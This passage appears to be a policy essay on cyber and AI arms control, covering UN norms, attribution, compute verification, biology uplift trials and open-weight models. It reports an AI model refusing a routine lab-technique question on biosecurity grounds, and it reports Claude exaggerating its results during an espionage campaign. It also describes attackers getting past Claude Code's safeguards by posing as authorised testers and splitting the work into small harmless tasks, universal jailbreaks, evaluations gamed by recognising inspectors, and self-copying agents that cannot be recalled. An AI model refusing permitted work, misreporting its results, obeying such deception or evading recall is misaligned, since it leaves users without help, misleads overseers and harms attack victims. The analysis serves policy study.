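| Conduct | A human must approve every attack | Nothing |

The researcher Helene Pleil, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*, would ban certain actions instead of the weapons themselves, much like the researchers who scored 24 weapons technologies. The table partly supports her. The NotPetya malware, which Western governments attribute to Russia, hit Ukraine in 2017 and spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and this was visible without inspections. But a rule on human approval also covers actions, and it is as hard to check as a weapons stockpile.

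A limit on targets has a different weakness. A ban on damaging power grids would not cover intruders who had gained access to a grid until they attacked it. In February 2024 American agencies said that hackers working for China, known as Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some critical networks in the United States for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. The group had not shut anything down. A ban on entering the grids' control systems would cover such intruders at once, but it would also forbid ordinary spying on those systems, so governments would be less willing to accept it.

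### The eleven UN norms of 2015

In July 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behaviour in peacetime. Three of them ask a state to refrain from harm or to stop others from causing it:

- it should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure;
- it should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, or use its own for attacks;
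- it should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts.

The other eight concern cooperation and good practice. States should work together on security, consider all relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident, help each other against criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online. They should also protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help from a country under attack, secure the supply chain for computer products, and report software flaws responsibly.

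On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow these norms. By coincidence, hackers cut off the electricity of about 225,000 customers in Ukraine on the same day. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denies responsibility. The attack was close to a clear example of what the norms prohibit, but there was no procedure for deciding whether a state had committed it.

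The norm on infrastructure is also limited to activity by a state that is "contrary to its obligations under international law". States disagree about which cyber operations international law forbids, so a government that considers its operation lawful can claim to have respected the norm. Roguski criticises the view that breaking into a foreign network is lawful unless it causes significant harm, because that view could leave even very large intrusions unregulated.

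### Should the rules become a treaty?

Russia first brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998 and has long wanted a binding treaty. China also favours binding rules. They argue that a state can ignore a voluntary norm without breaking the law. New rules could also settle questions that had not come up when the UN Charter was written, such as whether deleting a bank's records can amount to a use of force.

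Most Western states reply that international law already applies to cyber operations, and that governments should obey it before they write more. They also distrust the kind of treaty that has been proposed. In 2011 Russia and China proposed a code of conduct that covered information harmful to other countries' political and social stability, and a government could use such a rule to justify censorship.

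Nobody can verify compliance with the voluntary norms, which weakens the Western objection that nobody could verify compliance with a treaty. A treaty would at least make a proven violation unlawful and give the victim more legal options. However, the attacks on Ukraine undermine Russia's claim that the problem is the lack of a binding text.

Each side also suspects the other of wanting a treaty for unfair advantage. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, published an argument that China favours AI arms control because American courts would enforce the rules at home while the Communist Party would let its own members ignore them. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that talk of "arms control" could disguise one-sided limits that preserve America's lead. Yet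 it also recommends that the two countries report AI incidents to each other, which is the purpose of the channel Washington proposed.

### The UN's permanent mechanism

Until recently, the UN discussed limits on cyber-attacks between states in temporary groups. In July 2025, after four years of work, the last of these groups agreed by consensus to create the first permanent body on the subject, the Global Mechanism (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). All UN members can take part. The Mechanism covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for poorer countries, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. It will hold a full session every year, meetings of two thematic groups, and a review conference every five years, starting in 2030.

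The organisational session took place on 30 and 31 March 2026. Delegates elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair. Russia objected that states had approved her candidacy in advance through a procedure in which silence counts as consent, though it did not oppose her (Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026)). Russia and Iran also wanted to change the agenda for later sessions, and the meeting ended without agreement on that agenda (Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*).

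At the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, the Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements. It also wanted to improve the directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident, according to the Russian association NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The European Union asked states to start using the confidence-building measures they had already agreed on, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. The two positions overlap on communication, so a functioning directory is a more likely early result than a treaty.

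AI has only a small place in this process. The previous group's final report recognised that AI models had made malicious cyber activity easier, and delegations agreed that AI systems need to be secure. However, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the United States and Israel opposed discussing AI in detail, which they considered outside the mandate of both the old group and the new mechanism. The paper argues that the existing norms can cover AI without renegotiation, because they concern behaviour rather than particular tools. This is right for attacks that a government orders, but less obvious for those that an AI agent starts on its own.

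The mechanism also works by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, warns that progress will be slow if members take consensus to mean unanimity. The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. The working group on biological weapons holds its last session in the same week, which makes it harder for governments with few arms control diplomats to cover both.

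### Commercial hacking tools and the Pall Mall Process

A government without skilled hackers can buy hacking tools. Companies sell spyware that takes over a phone, and some governments have used it against journalists and opposition politicians. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with this trade. It brings together governments, technology companies, researchers and human rights groups.

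In Paris in April 2025, more than 20 states endorsed a voluntary code of practice on commercial hacking tools. They agreed to use the tools lawfully, supervise the agencies that have them and consider a seller's record before buying. The code relies on governments' buying power. If enough of them refuse to deal with a company that sells to repressive regimes, the company loses business. This doesn't require anyone to inspect the company's software.

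The main limit of the Pall Mall code is that Russia, China and Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, did not endorse it. AI could weaken the code further, because a government that can adapt an open-weight model may no longer need a specialised supplier of hacking tools. The Pall Mall members would then have to consider businesses that do not think of themselves as part of the hacking trade, such as firms that rent out computing power.

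### The 2015 US-China promise on commercial theft

The best test of a cyber agreement between rivals is the promise Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

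Earlier that month, *US China negotiating cyber arms control accord* described talks on a wider deal, in which each country would promise not to strike the other's infrastructure first. The final text contained no such promise, although both countries welcomed the UN experts' report.

Because of the words about intent, the deal did not ban ordinary espionage, which both countries wanted to continue. Earlier in 2015 the United States had discovered the theft of personal records on more than 21 million people from its Office of Personnel Management, and American officials suspected China. The deal would not have forbidden that theft, because the thieves probably wanted to identify American officials and spies.

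The two governments also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which met three times before Obama left office. They did not agree on any method for investigating a disputed theft.

#### What happened to the number of break-ins

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. The monthly number of break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it.

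There are several explanations, and more than one may be true:

- American pressure worked. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions shortly before Xi's visit.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption. Military hackers who had stolen secrets for private clients now had less freedom to do so.
- The work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were more selective and harder to detect. FireEye would then have recorded fewer break-ins even if the thefts were as valuable as before.

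The fall began before the promise, so the promise cannot have caused it, but the pressure that led to the promise may have. FireEye saw only part of the world's networks, so it counted a sample of detected break-ins, not all theft. Even so, a drop this large is hard to dismiss. The hackers most likely became less active and more careful.

#### The later accusations

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, who had moved to the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing information from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies. Prosecutors said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the theft violated the promise. China denied the accusations.

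By 2018 China and the United States were in a trade war, so China had less to lose from American anger. This suggests that the threat of sanctions had supported China's promise, and that the threat weakened when relations were already bad. People who expect China to cheat can point to its conduct in 2018, and supporters of agreements can point to the quieter period before it, but both views leave out this change in relations.

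In any case, the wording made accusations hard to prove, because a Chinese agency that copies the plans of a jet engine may want them for the air force, a state-owned manufacturer or both. Compliance with a future agreement would be easier to judge if the agreement protected a defined category of target, such as hospitals, whatever the intruder's motive.

### How attribution works

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and which state, if any, is responsible. It usually has three stages.

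1. *Technical traces.* Analysts examine the malicious code, the servers it contacted and the attackers' habits, such as their working hours and mistakes. They compare these with earlier attacks. This may link an intrusion to a known group, but a server in Shanghai does not prove that the person using it works for China.
2. *Intelligence.* A government may have informants, intercepted messages or access to the attackers' own computers. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had penetrated a Russian hacking group and watched its members through a security camera.
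3. *A political decision.* Leaders decide whether to accuse another state, and how much evidence to release. Details might convince allies, but they might also show the attackers where the spy or the camera is.

Under the general law on state responsibility, the acts of private hackers count as a state's own if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If a government merely tolerates the hackers, their attacks do not count as its own, but it may still breach its duty of due diligence.

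False traces can delay the identification of an attacker. In February 2018 malware disrupted the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained features that pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that one of these features was forged. Britain and the United States formally blamed Russian military intelligence in October 2020. A delay of more than two and a half years is acceptable for a criminal indictment but too long for a state deciding whether to retaliate.

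Borghard and Lonergan add that a state that detects a violation must also persuade the other parties, who may lack the skills to check its evidence. A shared technical body could help with detection, but it could do much less to help with persuasion, since few agencies would give it their secrets.

### What AI changes

An AI agent can quickly find a flaw, use it and move to the next computer, even while the victim's staff are asleep. American and Chinese experts who meet unofficially warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave either government with only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). Automatic counter-attacks would increase the danger. To be lawful, a system that launched them would have to make complex legal and factual judgements by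 itself, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*. If it relied on forged evidence of where an attack came from, it would attack the wrong country.

The number of skilled people a state has limits what it can attack today. Russia's cyber operations became cruder within weeks of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine as it used up its prepared tools, according to research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, which cites this case, predicts that autonomous agents will remove much of this limit because an attacker could run many copies at once.

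Forging a rival's style took expert work in 2018. A model can now imitate another group's coding habits and write comments in fluent Korean, at any hour. Even without deliberate forgery, groups that use the same model may leave similar traces, which would weaken one of the main ways to tell them apart.

A government could try to avoid responsibility for a cyber-attack by acting through a proxy. Suppose it gives a private contractor an AI agent and a general instruction to weaken a neighbour's economy. The contractor starts the agent, which chooses to attack a port. The government and the contractor can both say that they did not select the target. A treaty could close this gap by making a state responsible for the acts of any agent it supplies for hostile use.

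In early 2025, Rice and Lindsey Curtet's panel of cyber experts expected AI to affect mainly the speed and volume of attacks and the number of attackers, without changing the nature of cyber risk much. That still describes most attacks well, but it fits the break-in at Hugging Face less well because the people who started the agents had not chosen the victim.

AI can also make attribution easier. An attacker who uses a company's hosted model leaves a record of their instructions on that company's servers, along with account and payment details. Investigators of older attacks rarely had such direct evidence. A careful state will avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but the first widely reported case involved a hosted model.

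### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had stopped an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. According to Anthropic, they persuaded it that it was doing authorised security tests for a legitimate firm, and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

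Anthropic said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as unsupported by evidence.

Independent security researchers complained that Anthropic did not publish the usual technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so other companies could not look for the same intruders or check the claim about China. They also objected that Anthropic calculated the 80 to 90% figure itself and did not explain how. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. Some critics suspected Anthropic of marketing, since it sells AI for cyber defence and favours regulation.

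The announcement did include details that were bad for marketing, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude had often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have found passwords that did not work. The technical part of Anthropic's account became more believable in July 2026, when several hundred agents carried out a real intrusion that outside investigators examined. But that intrusion does not help to show who was behind the earlier campaign. Later commentary, including Just Security's article and Foreign Affairs' *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), repeats the attribution to China without new evidence.

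Even if Anthropic is right about everything, it is unclear whether China broke a promise. Spying on a government agency violates neither the UN norms nor the 2015 agreement. Spying on a chemical manufacturer would violate the agreement only if the purpose was to help Chinese companies, and Anthropic has not published enough to establish whether it was. Because a private company made the attribution, governments can either adopt its conclusion or require AI companies to hand over the relevant records so that officials can reach their own.

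### Proposals made in 2026

Most of the ideas officials discussed in 2026 were modest. Before the September summit, the United States suggested that American and Chinese AI laboratories could "police themselves" and share information on AI-directed cyber-attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical practices without negotiations. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* classes the two countries' dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures because they include no verification or enforcement.

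In November Donald Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Their understanding on human control of military decisions is also vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough or who would monitor compliance. An officer who starts an AI agent might satisfy the rule even if the agent then chooses its own targets for days.

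### A ban on AI agents in nuclear command systems

Just Security's article contains a more precise proposal from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It concerns AI agents that can run a whole cyber campaign on their own, at a level that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. States would promise not to deploy these agents against the systems that control nuclear weapons. They would also confirm that the existing norms on critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply to these agents.

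The researchers do not propose a complete ban on the agents, because they think states would refuse it. They have good evidence for this, since the White House promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both defence and disruption.

States could easily confirm existing norms. Doing so would add little to the law, since the Australian Army Research Centre already treats autonomous systems as tools and judges their use by its effects. But it would make it harder for a government to excuse an attack on a hospital by blaming the software.

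The promise on nuclear command is more ambitious, and its wording would need work, partly because of the ability threshold. If Chinese officers find an intruder in a missile warning network, they cannot tell whether it is an advanced agent, a simple one or a team of people in the United States, and any of these would alarm them. A ban on all cyber operations against nuclear command would be easier to apply but harder to agree on, because both countries probably want to spy on each other's nuclear forces. The researchers' proposal restricts only autonomous agents, which leaves room for human spies, who can at least stop and ask for instructions.

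Accidents are a more serious problem. Some American early-warning satellites support both nuclear and conventional operations. An agent ordered to disrupt conventional missile defences might enter a network that also carries nuclear warnings, even though nobody had deployed it against nuclear command. Dubber and Lazar, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, add that military agents could copy themselves and hide in many places, so the state that launched one might be unable to recall it. The promise should therefore require states to restrict where their agents can go and how they can spread.

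An agent can only avoid a system it recognises. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem, an electronic version of the red cross that would mark protected computers in hospitals. A similar mark on nuclear command systems would help attackers find them, so states would have to rely on a general description and on their own intelligence about what to avoid.

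Nobody could verify the promise before a violation, and a victim might keep an intrusion secret to avoid revealing a weakness. These problems are less damaging here than they were for commercial theft, because a state gains from stealing a trade secret but may be the first to suffer if it sets off a false nuclear alarm. Each side therefore has some reason to keep the promise even if it doubts the other. The temptation to break it would return in a war, when disabling the enemy's nuclear forces might look like the only way to survive.

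The two governments could add a duty to warn each other as soon as either learns that one of its agents has entered a nuclear system. In VOA's report on the planned incident channel, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of such an event should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A warning would not prove the intrusion was an accident, since an attacker could send the same message. It would be more convincing if it came with the means to find and shut down the agent, which an attacker would be reluctant to provide.

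## Testing and tracking the AI models themselves

Inspectors could examine the AI models an attacker would use, rather than wait for an attack. Researchers have developed several ways to monitor models and the chips they run on, but most of these show how much computing a country does and reveal very little about what people ask its models to do.

### Six ways to watch a data centre

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for the large-scale computing that leading models need. Each could provide evidence on its own, so a state that defeated one layer would still have to defeat the others.

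| Layer | What it observes | Risk to secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A log of what each chip runs | High if someone tampers with the chip, which handles the model itself | Simple versions are common, but none is proven against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | High unless both sides have vetted the device | Needs development, though some versions could fit existing chips |
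| Sensors | Physical signs of work, such as power use | Low for the readings, higher for the checks that go with them | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Depends on what employees may report, and to whom | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
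| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | The monitored state cannot set a limit | Already exists, but outsiders can rarely check the evidence |

The sensors depend on a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting:

1. The data centre declares every job its chips have done.
2. Verifiers run a sample of those jobs again, in a small computer centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.
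3. They estimate from power use how much work the chips did in total.
4. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all of it, too little is left for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and verifiers confirm 7 million of them. At a typical rate of work, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours would allow about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a third of the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The verifiers could therefore rule out a run above the ceiling in that month, but a cheat might combine the unconfirmed chip-hours from several months.

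Scher and Thiergart also consider simpler tools. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. States could do this immediately if they were willing to let foreigners into the building. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers in different parts of the world. This would reveal much less than an inspection would, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its answers.

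Another of their proposals would limit the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still run a model that answers written questions, but it could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model. Inspectors would not need to see any code, so little confidential information would be revealed. However, the limit would still allow the activity that a treaty on misuse needs to control, because criminals misuse a model by asking it questions.

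A secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work is one of the more promising tools still in development. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### What computing records miss

The 200,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example are too few for a very large training run, but they would let a model that needs eight chips run for 25,000 hours, which could give a weapons programme a great deal of advice. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and confine their proposals to computing that takes thousands of chips for months. They point out that verifying smaller uses would require more precise and more intrusive methods, perhaps even extending to consumer hardware.

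Two of their layers might still cover small-scale use of a leading model. If the model's parameters stayed encrypted and only monitored chips could decrypt them, a verifier could in principle know about every use. This works only if no copy has ever leaked, so it cannot apply to an open-weight model.

Computing records can also miss small biology models that fall below training thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a relatively lightweight model can design toxins or new viruses that infect bacteria after further training on detailed genetic or structural data. Adapting a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so a threshold that caught the original training would probably still miss the adaptation.

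These specialised models are also harder to use than a chatbot, which offers some protection. An AI agent could remove that protection by operating them for a novice. *2025 in Review*, by SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI, reports that agents could use protein-design tools effectively but applied them inconsistently. If a treaty required only separate tests of chatbots and biology models, those tests would not show what the two can do together.

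### Checking the safeguards on a hosted model

Verification of a treaty could be more effective if inspectors checked AI developers instead of their customers. Baker and colleagues include rules that would require developers to test their leading models for dangerous abilities, filter certain requests and check the models' answers. Inspectors would then need to establish that the test result is genuine, that customers get the same model the inspectors tested, and that the filters are on.

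The cheapest method is to pose as a customer, as NIST plans to do with DNA suppliers. An inspector opens an account and asks for help with something dangerous. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise the inspector and behave better than usual. Inspectors also cannot test models this way if a company or an army uses them only internally.

A stronger method uses a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The company loads its model, the inspectors load their questions, and the chip releases the score without showing either side the other's secrets. Inspectors could later compare the tested model's digital fingerprint with that of the model customers use. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon, but doubt that existing chips could resist attacks by a well-resourced government.

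Even an honest company's safeguards can fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, which summarises the institute's first trends report, says that some systems resisted much better than others, usually because their developers had put more effort into defending them. A treaty that required companies to make misuse impossible would put every company in breach. These findings are a reason to require a defined amount of effort instead, such as having outside testers attack each model for a minimum period.

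### Computer-based tests of biological ability

Written tests are the cheapest of the capability evaluations that could trigger a developer's duties. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts by early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it and novices with AI help scored 28%, while recent models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. The novices may have used weaker models than these, but they also seem to have got much less out of their models than they could have.

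*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on a wider set of computer-based tests. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. A treaty triggered by "fourfold uplift" would have to specify which ratio it meant, because this result is above four when measured by odds but below four when measured by accuracy. AI made no clear difference on one test, which asked for long written answers about virology.

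According to Transformer, non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet, and AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory.

Inspectors can repeat a computer-based test within days of a new model's completion, using the same questions in every country. A treaty could therefore use the results to trigger a duty to investigate further or take temporary precautions. The results are weak evidence that a novice could carry out the work, because writing a good protocol doesn't require the manual skill needed to follow it. Developers also have a reason to make a model score lower if a high score would make it harder to sell, so inspectors should choose the questions and keep them secret.

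### The novice laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Luca Righetti, who argued that biological knowledge alone does not show uplift, was a senior author.

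The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, and they also did two simpler tasks, handling liquids and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and trained them only in safety and the use of AI. Participants also had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

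Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and succeeded about six days sooner. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because videos show how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like.

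After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate reduction, no effect and more than a doubling.

Suppose a treaty imposed duties on any model that doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial could not show whether these models had reached that threshold, so the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. If an inspectorate had to prove a doubling, the developers would escape the duties, but if developers had to rule one out, they would all be subject to them. With evidence this uncertain, the burden of proof matters more than whether the threshold is a doubling or a tripling.

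A larger trial would give a clearer answer. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. By a standard approximation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part. Few developers could organise a trial that size for every new model, and a treaty could hardly make them wait for the results.

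Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A real attempt would be harder than the trial because the attacker would have to find a laboratory and obtain materials, but a real attacker might also have more than eight weeks, better tools and more practice with AI. The models in the trial had no safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, so the result describes what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer would have got from them.

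#### What the transcripts showed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND published an analysis of what participants had asked the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right fragments from a bank of 17, entirely on a computer if they wished.

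Twelve people in the AI group produced the correct DNA, out of 29 who could have done so according to their notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right fragments, which made it look as if most had failed because they lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right combination in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method to join the pieces.

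The success rate at the practical step may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The researchers expect future trials to find greater uplift.

This is a good reason not to treat the trial as proof that newer models are safe. But it doesn't prove that they are dangerous, because nobody repeated the laboratory work with them. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the rest. If so, better advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests.

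#### How much uplift is too much

Negotiators could not set the threshold from a measurement of uplift alone, even an exact one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

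The estimate shows why a treaty should not equate uplift with risk. A novice who can make a virus still needs a motive, a dangerous starting point and a way to avoid arrest. But the estimate is a judgement, and such judgements can be wrong. Experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Governments could use the estimate to compare possible thresholds but should not write it into a treaty.

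### The thresholds companies set themselves

Developers already apply such thresholds under their own policies. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. This version of the burden of proof, in which uncertainty leads to more safeguards, is the one that would have covered every model in the laboratory trial.

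Anthropic said in June, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its higher CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The two findings are compatible because a model can help a well-funded team considerably without enabling it to develop a novel weapon.

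A treaty could borrow this structure, with one threshold for help to novices and another for help to experts. The novice threshold suits a treaty aimed at terrorists, while the expert threshold matters more for a government that might supply a model to another country's weapons programme. But a treaty could not simply adopt Anthropic's conclusion, because the company wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation, decided the result and can change its policy whenever it likes. A common standard would require an outside body to repeat the evaluation and governments to agree on what "significantly" means.

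### A simulated network attack

Cyber evaluations can resemble real attacks more closely, because a simulated network is still a computer network. One AISI test requires an AI model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. In April 2026 a model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and in May a newer version did so in six of ten.

This is strong evidence that the model can carry out such an attack, since one success is enough to show that. It would support a duty to restrict access, or to warn the operators of important networks. Whether the model's ability changed between April and May is less certain. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

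Inspectors would need many attempts to tell whether a model meets a threshold expressed as a success rate. Suppose a treaty applied to any model that completed the attack at least half the time, and inspectors gave each model ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed four times or fewer in 38% of such tests, and inspectors would wrongly conclude that the treaty did not apply to it. Inspectors can repeat a software test much more cheaply than a laboratory trial.

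A low success rate may also be a poor measure of safety. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real network, an early failure might alert the defenders, so the true figure could be much lower. The test also measures the model by itself, so a treaty that required proof of uplift would need a separate comparison with people using other tools.

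### Open-weight models and the four-month lag

Publishers cannot control an open-weight model after releasing it, so inspectors should test it before release, in the most dangerous form that a skilled user could give it. Because the laboratory trial did not use safety classifiers, its method suits these models better than it suits an ordinary chatbot service.

Restricting a capability in closed models works only until an open-weight model has the same capability. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models overall, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to recent measurements.

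If a company restricted a closed model in early January because it had crossed a threshold, a comparable open-weight model would be available by about early May. For a cyber ability, it would be available between early May and early August. An annex procedure that allows 30 days for objections and another 60 before a change takes effect would delay the restriction by three months. The restriction would then be useful for about one month overall, or one to four months for a cyber ability. The threshold and its duties would therefore have to be in force before the model was ready.

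The lag also makes laboratory trials too slow to serve as a trigger for individual models. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026. If open-weight models lag by four months, they would have caught up with the tested models by then. These trials are better used to check whether the quick tests predict anything, so that governments know how far to trust those tests.

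These estimates are rough. The lag is an average over many tasks, and neither figure measures biology alone. Open-weight developers may also learn from the answers of closed models. If so, restricting access to a closed model could slow them down and stay effective for longer than the average lag suggests. The restriction could become ineffective sooner if someone stole the model.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a small example of what happens when only closed models have limits. A researcher and his colleague, an expert in a routine technique for removing human cells from clinical samples, asked several models about the technique. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 (at its highest effort setting), gave complete answers, and DeepSeek's cost five cents. The colleague graded both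 answers at 85% and graded an answer from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%.

The test shows how a restriction can burden honest scientists while leaving everyone else an easy alternative. The scientists will probably switch to the open-weight models, as an attacker would, and the companies with safeguards will lose customers to those without them. Because the test used only one harmless question and one expert grader, it is not evidence that the open-weight models could help make a weapon.

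A treaty could make a limit last longer by applying it to the publication of open-weight models, provided the countries where their developers work joined. Since leading open-weight models come from China, an agreement without China would do little to extend the four months. Even a universal treaty could only stop the capability of freely available models from rising further, because it could not take back models already published.

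### What defenders can do with four months

Supporters of limits reply that a temporary restriction is still useful if defenders get the new ability first. A company can give a restricted model to people who repair software or develop vaccines while keeping it from the public. Defenders get another head start with each new generation of models, even though each restriction soon expires.

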